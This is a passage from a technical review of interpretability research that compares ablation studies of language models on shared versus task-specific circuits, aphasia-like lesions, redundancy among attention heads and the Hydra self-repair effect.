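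AlKhamissi and colleagues selected their units by t-value, which partly addresses this concern. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would not change its t-value, so large activations alone would not put a unit in the top 1%. But some outliers may also respond differently to sentences and non-words, and a small random sample would usually miss them. The control does not exclude this possibility, because its random units matched the language units in number but not in size of activation. AlKhamissi and colleagues could test it by ablating equally active units with low t-values, or by replacing the language units' activations with averages instead of zeros.

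### Opposite deficits across 46 tasks

A more recent study by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, comes much closer to a double dissociation, and its main experiments do not use zero ablation. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored every MLP neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activation.

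They then ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the altered problem, and measured accuracy on another task. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. The accuracy drops reported below are averages over pairs and models.

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
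|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | less than 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

On all three questions, this is the strongest of these studies. The deficits run in both directions, since ablating language neurons lowers accuracy on language tasks far more than ablating other neurons does, and the same holds for each kind of reasoning. Every ablation removed the same share of neurons. The spared tasks were vulnerable, because accuracy in each domain fell when Han and colleagues ablated neurons from that domain. Average accuracy before ablation was also similar across domains, between 81% and 85%. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating social-reasoning neurons lowers accuracy in that domain only about twice as much as ablating physical-reasoning neurons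 lowers accuracy on tasks outside physical reasoning. Han and colleagues got similar results with mean and zero ablation, so the pattern does not depend on the replacement value.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so a model could use the same neurons for them even if it did no reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of the words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

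Reasoning survived the loss of language neurons in Han and colleagues' study, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues found that ablating language units made every verbal task impossible. The two studies define language neurons or units by different contrasts. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which differ in almost everything that matters for reading, so their contrast can pick out units needed to understand any text. Han and colleagues compared phrases such as "the key" and "the keys", which differ only in number. A neuron that helps the model read both phrases equally well scores zero because its activation does not change. Han and colleagues therefore showed that the neurons that distinguish one answer from another are largely separate across domains, but their method leaves out machinery that works the same way on both problems in a pair, even if the domains share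 it.

This may also be why Hanna and colleagues found so little that was specific to formal tasks. They used similar pairs, but each circuit had to reproduce 85% of the model's performance, so the circuits included the MLP blocks that every task needs. Han and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring neurons and did not require them to be sufficient to perform a task. The difference in model size could also matter.

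### Imitating aphasia

Researchers can also look for separate mechanisms by testing whether different ablations impair the same ability in different ways. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) attempts this with aphasia, the loss of language ability through brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop grammatical words. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, and often substitute wrong words.

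The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, because a public database holds recordings of people with and without aphasia doing the same. They trained a classifier to sort transcripts into five classes: unimpaired speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder types together, and "model scrambles", meaning output such as loops and stray brackets that no patient would produce. For each target type they then searched for a set of attention heads, which they call a lesion:

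1. Set each head's output to zero by itself, and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier gives to the target type.
2. Ablate heads together in that order, adding more until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore heads wherever the probability stays above 0.5 without them.

The search produced Broca-like answers in 15 of 22 model-task combinations and Wernicke-like answers in 17. With 101 of its 1,600 heads ablated, Llama-2-13B-chat retold Cinderella as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me.", which the classifier labelled Broca's aphasia with a probability of 0.89.

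In 13 cases the search found both lesions for the same model and task. If two lesions L1 and L2 were random selections from a model's N heads, the expected number of shared heads would be

|L1| × |L2| / N.

For example, random lesions of 60 and 80 heads in a model with 1,024 heads would share about 4.7 heads on average (60 × 80 / 1,024). Across the 13 pairs, the lesions shared 517 heads, three times the number expected by chance, and the overlap was significant in 11 pairs. The median pair shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. However, it is easy to exceed chance here because any head whose loss disrupts speech in general will rank high in both searches. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a median correlation of 0.93.

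Lesions that share most of their heads can still produce different symptoms, because the symptom depends on the whole set of ablated heads. Suppose ablating ten heads makes a model's speech generally disordered. Ablating an eleventh might then break the speech into fragments, while ablating a different eleventh might leave it fluent but meaningless, so the classifier would label the two lesions differently. The models seem to behave similarly. When the researchers restored a single head while the model read the prompt, the target symptom usually disappeared, but 80% of the answers were scrambles and only 13% resembled unimpaired speech.

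A second experiment, which didn't use ablation, supports the same conclusion. The researchers calculated the average difference in the residual stream between when the model read patients' transcripts and when it read healthy speakers' transcripts. The differences for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia pointed in nearly the same direction. After the researchers subtracted what was common to all aphasia, the small remainders pointed away from each other.

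The lesions are poor evidence for separate mechanisms. The classifier's five probabilities add up to one, so an answer that scores above 0.5 for Broca's aphasia must score below 0.5 for Wernicke's. The opposite labels are therefore partly built into the scoring, and establishing opposite deficits would require separate measures of grammar and meaning. The search stops at whatever number of heads achieves the label, so it does not match the lesions in size. The lesions also impaired the other abilities tested. The median lesioned model correctly answered 4 of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition, compared with 8.5 for the same models when intact. On multiple-choice questions about history and general facts, the median lesion reduced the probability of the right answer to about 41% of its former value.

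The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their target type of symptoms in only 1 of 184 scored answers to prompts that the search had not used. Adding the Broca or Wernicke direction to the residual stream of an intact model produced the target type in 67 of 153. The models' activations therefore carry some information that distinguishes the two types, but the search did not find heads whose removal reliably produces either one.

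## The case that circuits consist mostly of shared machinery

The lesions that made models sound aphasic removed mostly the same heads, and they also damaged abilities the researchers had not targeted. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in circuits for tasks as different as adding numbers and answering science questions. Their study is the most direct evidence for the view that most circuits consist of components shared by many tasks, so removing one does broad damage.

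### Building and testing the circuits

Li and Subramani used six tasks and five models. In Addition, the model adds two two-digit numbers. In Boolean Logic, it evaluates expressions such as "true and (false or true)". The other four tasks are IOI, CopyColors, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. CopyColors is a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage, and the two ARC tasks are multiple-choice questions from science exams. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

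Li and Subramani scored units with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), applying each to whole components and, separately, to MLP neurons. EAP-IG is the estimate that Hanna and colleagues applied to connections. RelP is similar but calculates the rate of change under modified rules, which are meant to come closer to the real effect of overwriting the unit. The two methods often pick different units for the same task, but the main findings held for both.

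For each of 1,000 example questions, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. They call this the circuit of that example. The circuit of the task, or consensus circuit, consists of the units that recur in at least half of the examples:

S = {units that belong to the circuits of at least 500 of the 1,000 examples}.

They then set the units in S to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other questions.

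They did the same with a random set from outside S, matched in its numbers of heads and MLP blocks, which they call a capacity-conserved control. The necessity score compares the two:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model.

The specificity gap compares S with the circuits of other tasks instead of a random set. If L(A, B) is the accuracy that task A loses when B's circuit is removed, then

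gap(A) = L(A, A) − average of L(A, B) over all other tasks B.

Suppose an intact model scores 90% on each of three tasks, and ablations cost it the following numbers of points:

| Task tested | A's circuit removed | B's circuit removed | C's circuit removed | Matched random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 62 | 15 |
| B | 55 | 57 | 56 | 12 |
| C | 50 | 49 | 51 | 6 |

Task A loses 60 points without its own circuit and 15 without the random set, so the necessity of its circuit is (60 − 15) / 90 = 0.5. The other two circuits also score 0.5. But A also loses an average of 60 points when either B's or C's circuit is removed instead, so its specificity gap is 0. The gaps for B and C are 1.5 points each. If A had lost only 10 points without B's circuit and 20 without C's, its gap would have been 45 points and its necessity still 0.5.

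The gap compares losses on the same task, so a task's fragility alone doesn't give it a large gap. Circuit size can still distort the gap, because ablating a larger circuit may do more damage to every task. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG neuron circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons, while the one for CopyColors has about 6,900. This difference would raise the gap of the task with the largest circuit and lower the others. If the extra damage is the same for all tasks, it cancels out in the average over tasks, because each circuit has equal weight as a task's own circuit and as another task's circuit. The average gap is therefore safer evidence than the gap for one task.

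### Necessary without being specific

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, in points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Ablating a component circuit usually did more damage than ablating a random set, and necessity was clearly positive for every task except Boolean Logic. But ablating another task's circuit reduced a task's accuracy almost as much as ablating its own. A circuit can therefore do more damage than a random set without being specific to its task. Most components matter little to any given task, so ablating components that every task needs will do more damage than ablating a random set, whichever task was used to find them.

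These numbers are harder to interpret because the component circuits often leave too few MLP blocks for a proper control. Under EAP-IG, the Addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks of each Llama model, 35 of the 36 in Qwen3 4B and about 24 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. A random set drawn from outside such a circuit can't have the same mix of MLP blocks and heads. If MLP blocks matter more than heads to most tasks, part of the measured necessity comes from this mismatch. In the two Gemma models, RelP circuits contain at most half of the MLP blocks, so a matched control is possible, and their average necessity is only 0.11 and 0.08. This may be because ablating those circuits does less damage, or because ablating a control with so many MLP blocks does more.

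Second, the gap would also be near zero if every ablation ruined the model. A Llama model with all its MLP blocks set to zero is unlikely to do anything well, so we can learn little about how it adds from the damage caused by removing its Addition circuit. Smaller circuits give a fairer test. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components for each example (3 to 12 components), the Addition circuit was specific in most models. When they kept the top 5% or more, nearly all the specificity disappeared.

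Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they included only about 4% of the neurons that the method ranked as most important for a typical question. This is still more than chance, since no neuron would appear in the circuits of half the examples if each circuit were a random 10% of neurons. Removing a neuron circuit also affected other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, Addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy on average when another task's neuron circuit was removed, compared with 55% to 100% when their own was removed.

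Coverage was still low when features replaced neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits and nearly the same specificity gap. The feature circuits covered 17% of an average example's circuit, compared with 9% for neuron circuits and more than 90% for component circuits.

The feature circuits suggest why removing the consensus circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples had no effect on accuracy. When Li and Subramani instead ablated the top features of each example separately, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. A consensus circuit excludes the name-selecting features by construction,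 so unchanged accuracy after its removal is not evidence that the model does IOI without specific machinery.

### The shared core and what is left over

Even if two component circuits overlap heavily, the components that belong to only one of them could still be specific to its task. To test this, Li and Subramani used stricter circuits, made only of components that appeared in every example. They split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task, then ablated each part separately.

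Removing the shared core caused the largest loss on every task except Addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. For Boolean Logic, IOI and CopyColors, it harmed that task little more than removing a matched random set did. Li and Subramani suggest these components are either noise from the discovery method or relevant but unable to support the task by themselves.

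Addition lost 95% of its accuracy when the components exclusive to its circuit were removed, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. This shows that whole components can be specific to a task and that the method can detect such components. However, this is a single dissociation, so Addition may just be more fragile than the other tasks.

The overlap partly follows from the size of the circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components is about 24 units, and the model has 26 MLP blocks. Any two circuits of 23 MLP blocks must share at least 20 of them. It is therefore unsurprising that any two EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models overlapped by at least 0.62, where 1 means identical, and that the Boolean Logic and IOI circuits were identical in one model.

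The Llama and Qwen models have many more heads, so overlap between their circuits is better evidence of shared machinery. Llama 3.2 3B has 700 components, and its task circuits have around 60 each. Two random sets of that size would share about five components. Its EAP-IG circuits share about 30 per pair on average, and 17 components appear in the circuits for all six tasks.

Of those 17 components, 14 are MLP blocks, whose function Li and Subramani did not investigate. The other three are attention heads, two of which have fairly clear roles. One is an attention sink. From the end of the prompt, it directs 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text, which contains no information about the question. Another directs 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, where it concentrates on whatever the task is about, such as the digits in Addition and the names in IOI. The third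 divides its attention between the opening marker and the body, where it attends more to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

### Infrastructure or coarse units

Li and Subramani offer three explanations for the overlap. The first is that MLP blocks perform operations that every task needs, which may include storing knowledge, converting tokens into a form that later layers can use, or adjusting information about position. If so, the broad damage from ablating them is real, but it is not evidence of how the model performs any particular task.

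The second is that components are too coarse to separate distinct mechanisms. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If Addition uses some of them and IOI uses others, removing the block will hurt performance on both. Networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so two tasks could use different features of the same head.

The neuron results support the second explanation. Every neuron in these circuits lies inside an MLP block, and the component circuits share many of these blocks. Removing one task's neurons damages performance on that task most, so the shared blocks must contain parts that matter more to one task than to another. Han and colleagues found the same in much larger models across 46 tasks.

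But the neuron circuits could not have revealed much infrastructure even if it exists. Like Han and colleagues' method, both discovery methods give a score near zero to a neuron that behaves the same way on the original and altered inputs, even if the model's performance depends heavily on it. A whole block gets a high score if enough of its neurons change, and ablating the block also removes the neurons that don't. Broad damage could come from losing those unchanging neurons, or from losing separate neurons for several tasks at once.

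An experimenter could distinguish the two by separately ablating two sets of neurons within the shared blocks: those that belong to no task's circuit, and those of all six circuits together. If ablating the first set damaged every task, the blocks would contain infrastructure. If only ablating the second did, the component-level circuits would be bundles of separate mechanisms. Both sets would have to contain the same number of neurons, and the experimenter should repeat the test, replacing activations with averages instead of zeros. Li and Subramani's component gaps stayed small with averages, at 1.6 and 6.9 points.

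### One algorithm for several tasks

The third explanation is that tasks share components because the model solves them in the same way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made the best-known case for this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, which compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects. A typical question lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on Colored Objects, and first confirmed that the larger model has an IOI circuit with the same kinds of head as the smaller one.

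The two tasks may need similar steps, although they look different. In Colored Objects, as in IOI, duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, here "pencil". Content gatherer heads, which replace IOI's inhibition heads, then bring information about the pencil to the end of the question, and mover heads copy a colour. The repeated word determines which positions the mover heads attend to in Colored Objects and which they avoid in IOI.

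The IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either one (78%). Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head are important only for IOI, and three content gatherer heads are important only for Colored Objects.

Merullo and colleagues then used the IOI circuit to predict how to improve the model's performance on the other task. GPT-2 Medium always outputs one of the three colours in the question, but it is correct only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads are active but don't help, because they spread their attention over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. The mover heads also responded as they would in IOI, attending less to the wrong options and contributing about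 three times as much to the right answer.

This is stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than the overlap is. General infrastructure would also appear in both circuits, but then we would have no reason to expect redirecting four heads in a way learned from IOI to correct answers about colours. However, the experimenters had to specify which answers were wrong. The experiment shows that the connection between inhibition and mover heads works for colours, although the unmodified model does not use it effectively there.

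Overlap was also much lower with less similar tasks. Merullo and colleagues found that the greater-than circuit has 18 components and shares three with the IOI circuit and four with the Colored Objects circuit. Their circuit for naming a country's capital has 16 components, four of which appear in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. All four are mover heads, which copy the capital to the output. These overlaps are between 7% and 10% of the heads and blocks in either circuit, using the same measure as the 78% figure.

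Li and Subramani, by contrast, found high overlap even between Addition and the ARC questions. The results probably differ mainly because Merullo and colleagues built their circuits for IOI and Colored Objects from attention heads and let the MLP blocks respond normally. Their circuits therefore exclude the MLP blocks, which make up most of Li and Subramani's shared core. The remaining heads reflect how the model moves and copies information, which can differ a great deal between tasks.

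In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) looked for reuse among tasks designed to be related. They trained a small transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" gives the whole string twice and "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols. For each operation, they learned which individual numbers output by the attention and MLP modules were needed, and replaced the rest with averages.

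Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, which is not clearly above chance, because two random sets the size of the largest circuit would overlap by 0.24. That circuit, for an operation that reverses the order of two strings, kept 39% of the numbers. The circuits for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, which is more than chance. But these three were worse at each other's tasks than many pairs with less overlap, so sharing units does not guarantee that circuits can do each other's tasks.

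Running one operation's circuit on another's task gave clearer evidence. The circuits for "echo", "repeat" and "swap" could all copy, but the copy circuit, the smallest of the ten, could do none of the other three operations. The larger circuits contain most of the copy circuit. We would expect this if the model uses copying as a step in the other operations.

Some combinations also gained abilities. Neither the circuit for "repeat" nor the one for "reverse" could echo, but a circuit containing the units of both did so with 78% accuracy. However, combining the circuit for "reverse" with the one for "swap" lowered accuracy on "reverse" from 96% to 45%. A combined circuit is also larger than either part, so it should be compared with one circuit plus an equally large random set of units.

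### Separating a shared algorithm from a shared format

Two tasks may use the same units because they have the same kind of input or output. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for two tasks answered "yes" or "no", where shared heads could be weighing evidence in both tasks or merely producing the answer. Li and Subramani's multiple-choice tasks have the same problem. Under RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors and the ARC tasks overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86, although one task requires reading a colour from a passage and the others require scientific knowledge.

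An experimenter can separate the two by varying the format and the operation one at a time. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did this in five models. They found similar circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", although the two expressions share no symbols. They found a different circuit when the model had to spell out the first expression instead of calculating it. They built their circuits from connections, and compared both how much the circuits overlapped and how well each performed the other tasks. By these measures, the circuits for arithmetic and grammar were largely separate, even when both tasks required working out which parts of an expression belong together. Overlap therefore followed the operation more closely than the wording, as the shared-algorithm explanation predicts. The separation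 between arithmetic and grammar also counts against the idea that all circuits are mostly infrastructure, at least when the units are connections.

Shared units should also affect whether the model succeeds. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this with sums written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The 13 models solved a median of 87% of the sums in numerals but only 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. The overlap between the neurons used for numerals and those used for words fell in the same order, from 0.145 for English to 0.069 for Italian. Models with more overlap were better at sums in English, with a correlation of 0.75. On individual questions, the models almost never gave the right answer when the neurons for numerals contributed little.

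The shared neurons contribute less on questions that the model gets wrong, which would be hard to explain if they were just infrastructure that every input uses. Even so, de Varda and colleagues caution that they measured only which neurons two formats share, and cannot infer what those neurons compute.

Another test is to measure how the overlap between circuits changes as an experimenter admits lower-ranked neurons to each one. If tasks shared a large pool of general-purpose neurons, the overlap should keep growing. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, the overlap instead peaks in a small group of top-ranked neurons and then declines. This suggests that the formats share a small set of arithmetic neurons and that each also uses neurons specific to it.

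Conversely, tasks can share a procedure but not the units that carry it out. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes six instruction-following tasks in which heads and neurons divide the work in much the same way across tasks, but restoring the neurons found for one task usually helps that task most. Merullo and colleagues saw signs of this in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, IOI and Colored Objects shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on Colored Objects. In such a model, ablating the most important heads for each task could produce a double dissociation between two tasks that the model solves in the same way.

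## The case that a missing effect may hide redundancy

When two heads do the same job, ablating either one may change nothing, because the other still does it. An experimenter who removes heads one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Some researchers therefore treat a missing effect as a possible sign of redundancy. They rely on a logical argument about how units combine, and on experiments in which removing two groups of heads together did far more damage than the separate removals would predict.

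### AND, OR and additive gates

Suppose units A and B both feed a unit C, which adds 3 to the logit difference when it works normally. C needs both inputs in an AND gate and only one in an OR gate. In an additive gate, each input supplies half of C's effect.

| Gate | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction (joint loss − separate losses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
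| Additive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

If two units form an OR gate, ablating either one alone has no effect, which is also the result when neither unit plays any part in the behaviour. Only ablating both reveals the difference. But an experimenter can't test every combination of units. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out which connections a circuit search can find in AND, OR and additive gates. Noising, which corrupts parts of the intact model, finds all the connections in AND and additive gates but misses some or all of those in an OR gate. Denoising, which restores parts of a corrupted run, finds all the connections in OR and additive gates but not all of those in AND gates.

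Suppose a noising search tests the OR gate's connections in turn and leaves each one corrupted if the behaviour survives. Corrupting A's connection has no effect, so it stays corrupted. Only B now carries the signal, so corrupting B's connection destroys the behaviour, and the search keeps that connection. If the search had begun with B, it would have kept A's connection instead. Faster methods estimate each connection's effect from a rate of change while everything else is intact, so they miss both connections. Denoising has the same problem with AND gates.

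A circuit that lacks half of an OR gate can still be faithful. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found that circuits built by noising alone were about as faithful as circuits of the same size built by combining noising and denoising. But removing the noising-only circuits from the model did less damage, as we would expect if part of each OR gate stayed behind.

Chen and colleagues also ran both searches separately for IOI and kept about the same number of connections from each. They classed a connection as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two AND connections into the same unit did about as much damage as removing one, but removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. The classes are approximate because some additive connections are misclassified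 when one search returns more connections than the other. However, almost all the connections into each OR gate came from heads with the same role in the published IOI circuit, as one would expect if those heads were redundant. AND gates usually combined heads with different roles.

### The discovery of backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the best-known case of redundancy by using path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the output. Path patching changes what a head sends straight to the logits but keeps the other heads from responding to the change. Three heads, the name movers, did most to raise the logit difference. When they removed all three and measured again, other heads were copying the name. They described these heads, the backup name movers, as the most surprising redundancy they had found.

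Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much damage ablating the two groups does, separately and together. On their IOI sentences, the intact model favoured the right name by 2.57 logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

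Removing both groups together reduced the margin by 1.30, but the reductions from removing each group separately add up to only 0.58. For random sets of 11 heads, the joint loss was about equal to the sum of the separate losses. The two groups therefore behave roughly like the inputs of an OR gate, though the match is imperfect because about half of the margin remained after all 11 heads were removed.

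When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the margin fell by only 0.28, although these heads had directly contributed 2.52 to it. In the intact model, the backups contributed 0.57 and the other 133 heads lowered the margin by 0.77. After the removal, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads contributed 0.39. The backups thus made up for about 1.1 of the missing 2.52, and the other heads made up for about 1.2. The other heads include the two negative name movers, so some of the compensation may have come from weaker opposition to the right name.

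### The Hydra effect

**Self-repair** occurs when behaviour survives an ablation better than the removed component's direct contribution would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it across whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

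For each attention layer and MLP block, they compared two quantities:

- The **direct effect** is what the layer's own output adds to the logit, with all other layers held constant.
- The **total effect** is how much the logit changes after resample ablation, when later layers can respond.

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than the layer's direct effect. We might expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

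To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the logit much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the **Hydra effect**, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The model had been trained without dropout, which disables random units during training, so self-repair does not depend on dropout.

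Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if the ablated layer had directly contributed 2.0 to the logit, later layers would restore about 1.4, and the logit would fall by only about 0.6.

Some of this compensation came from late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the most likely token. They lowered it less after an attention layer that had raised it was ablated. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering erasure. The size of the lost direct effect predicted the size of the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation at that layer came from reduced erasure.

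When removing a layer has little effect, an attention layer that then raises the logit of "baseball" may be doing the removed layer's work, but an MLP block that merely stops lowering that logit is not. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a unit whose output a later unit always cancels. Removing the first unit doesn't change the model's output, even though no other unit does its work. A large direct effect with a small total effect therefore indicates compensation, but an experimenter needs further tests to show that another unit has taken over the removed unit's work.

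### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed a method called conditional co-ablation to find the units that take over. The experimenter first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers. The method then scores every other head as a possible backup:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head by itself and measure how much the logits change.
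3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate again and measure the change from those new logits.
5. Subtract the first effect from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

The score is therefore

growth = effect with the primary set removed − effect with the primary set present.

Gong and colleagues measure each effect by the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. Raising all logits equally doesn't affect this measure, and it would leave the probabilities unchanged. The experimenter also doesn't need to know the right answer.

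The subtraction separates backups from heads that are always important. Suppose one head has an effect of 0.50 both before and after the primary set is removed, while another head's effect rises from 0.01 to 0.09. The first head has the larger effect after removal, but the second ranks higher as a possible backup because its effect grew by 0.08 while the first head's stayed the same.

A simple proof shows why measurements of individual units in the intact model may not be enough. Suppose the primary set, a backup b and an irrelevant unit n all have an activation of 1 in the intact model and 0 when ablated. Let q be the activation of the primary set, and let the signal that reaches the output be

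q + (1 − q) × b.

While q is 1, the signal is 1 whatever b does, so ablating b changes nothing. Ablating n also changes nothing, because n does not appear in the formula. Small changes to b or n have no effect either. The two units have the same activation, rate of change and ablation effect, so any score based on these measurements must be the same for both. Once the experimenter removes the primary set, q is 0 and the signal equals b. Ablating b now destroys the signal, while ablating n still does nothing.

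The proof assumes that the backup is perfectly dormant, and real backups may not be. It also doesn't cover scores that relate one unit to another. Gong and colleagues ranked heads, without removing anything, by how closely the strength of their output followed that of the name movers. They found the backups almost as well this way as with their own method.

### Testing the method on a known case

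To test conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues used it to rank the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would have an AUC of 0.5.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect when ablated alone | 0.603 |
| Best estimate of importance in the intact model | 0.665 |
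| Effect after removal of the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

An AUC of 0.941 still leaves errors near the top of the ranking because backups are rare. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were among the top 20.

Removing any important heads might change the model enough to produce a similar ranking. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them damaged IOI and changed the output. Using the 16 best matches as primary sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40. The method therefore detects something specific to the loss of the name movers.

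Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, so their labels might favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model, looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little directly. The list had five heads, three of them among Wang and colleagues' eight backups. Conditional co-ablation recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time.

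The selected heads also help preserve the behaviour. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues fixed the outputs of the top eight heads at their values in the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the loss. This reduced the margin by a further 0.90. Fixing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation between sets.

They then tested whether adding these heads makes a circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, and measured incompleteness as the gap between the two changes in logit difference. A circuit without backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads lowered it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50.

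This improvement does not show that the right heads were added. When heads were ranked only by their effect after removal, the top eight included only one of the eight documented backups, yet adding those heads lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18. Gong and colleagues therefore also removed the top eight heads together with the name movers, and compared the result with removing the documented backups instead. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 per sentence, only modestly better than the 1.24 for random heads, although the next-token probabilities matched much better than they did for random heads.

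The evidence outside IOI is weaker, because no other task has a documented set of backups. Across 12 tests with four kinds of primary set, growth usually predicted which heads helped to preserve the behaviour, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four heads that did most to continue repeated sequences, then removed ten more that their method had selected. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. But in three of the models, removing the ten heads with the largest effects in the intact model did even more damage.

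The method also has to start from a primary set. If an experimenter ablates an unfamiliar head and nothing happens, they can use conditional co-ablation to look for heads whose effects grow once that head is gone. This can fail if the behaviour depends on a larger redundant group and the experimenter has removed only one member. In IOI, removing a single name mover was enough to recover the backups with an AUC of 0.94, but removing one head may not be enough in other circuits.

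### A search that found no backup

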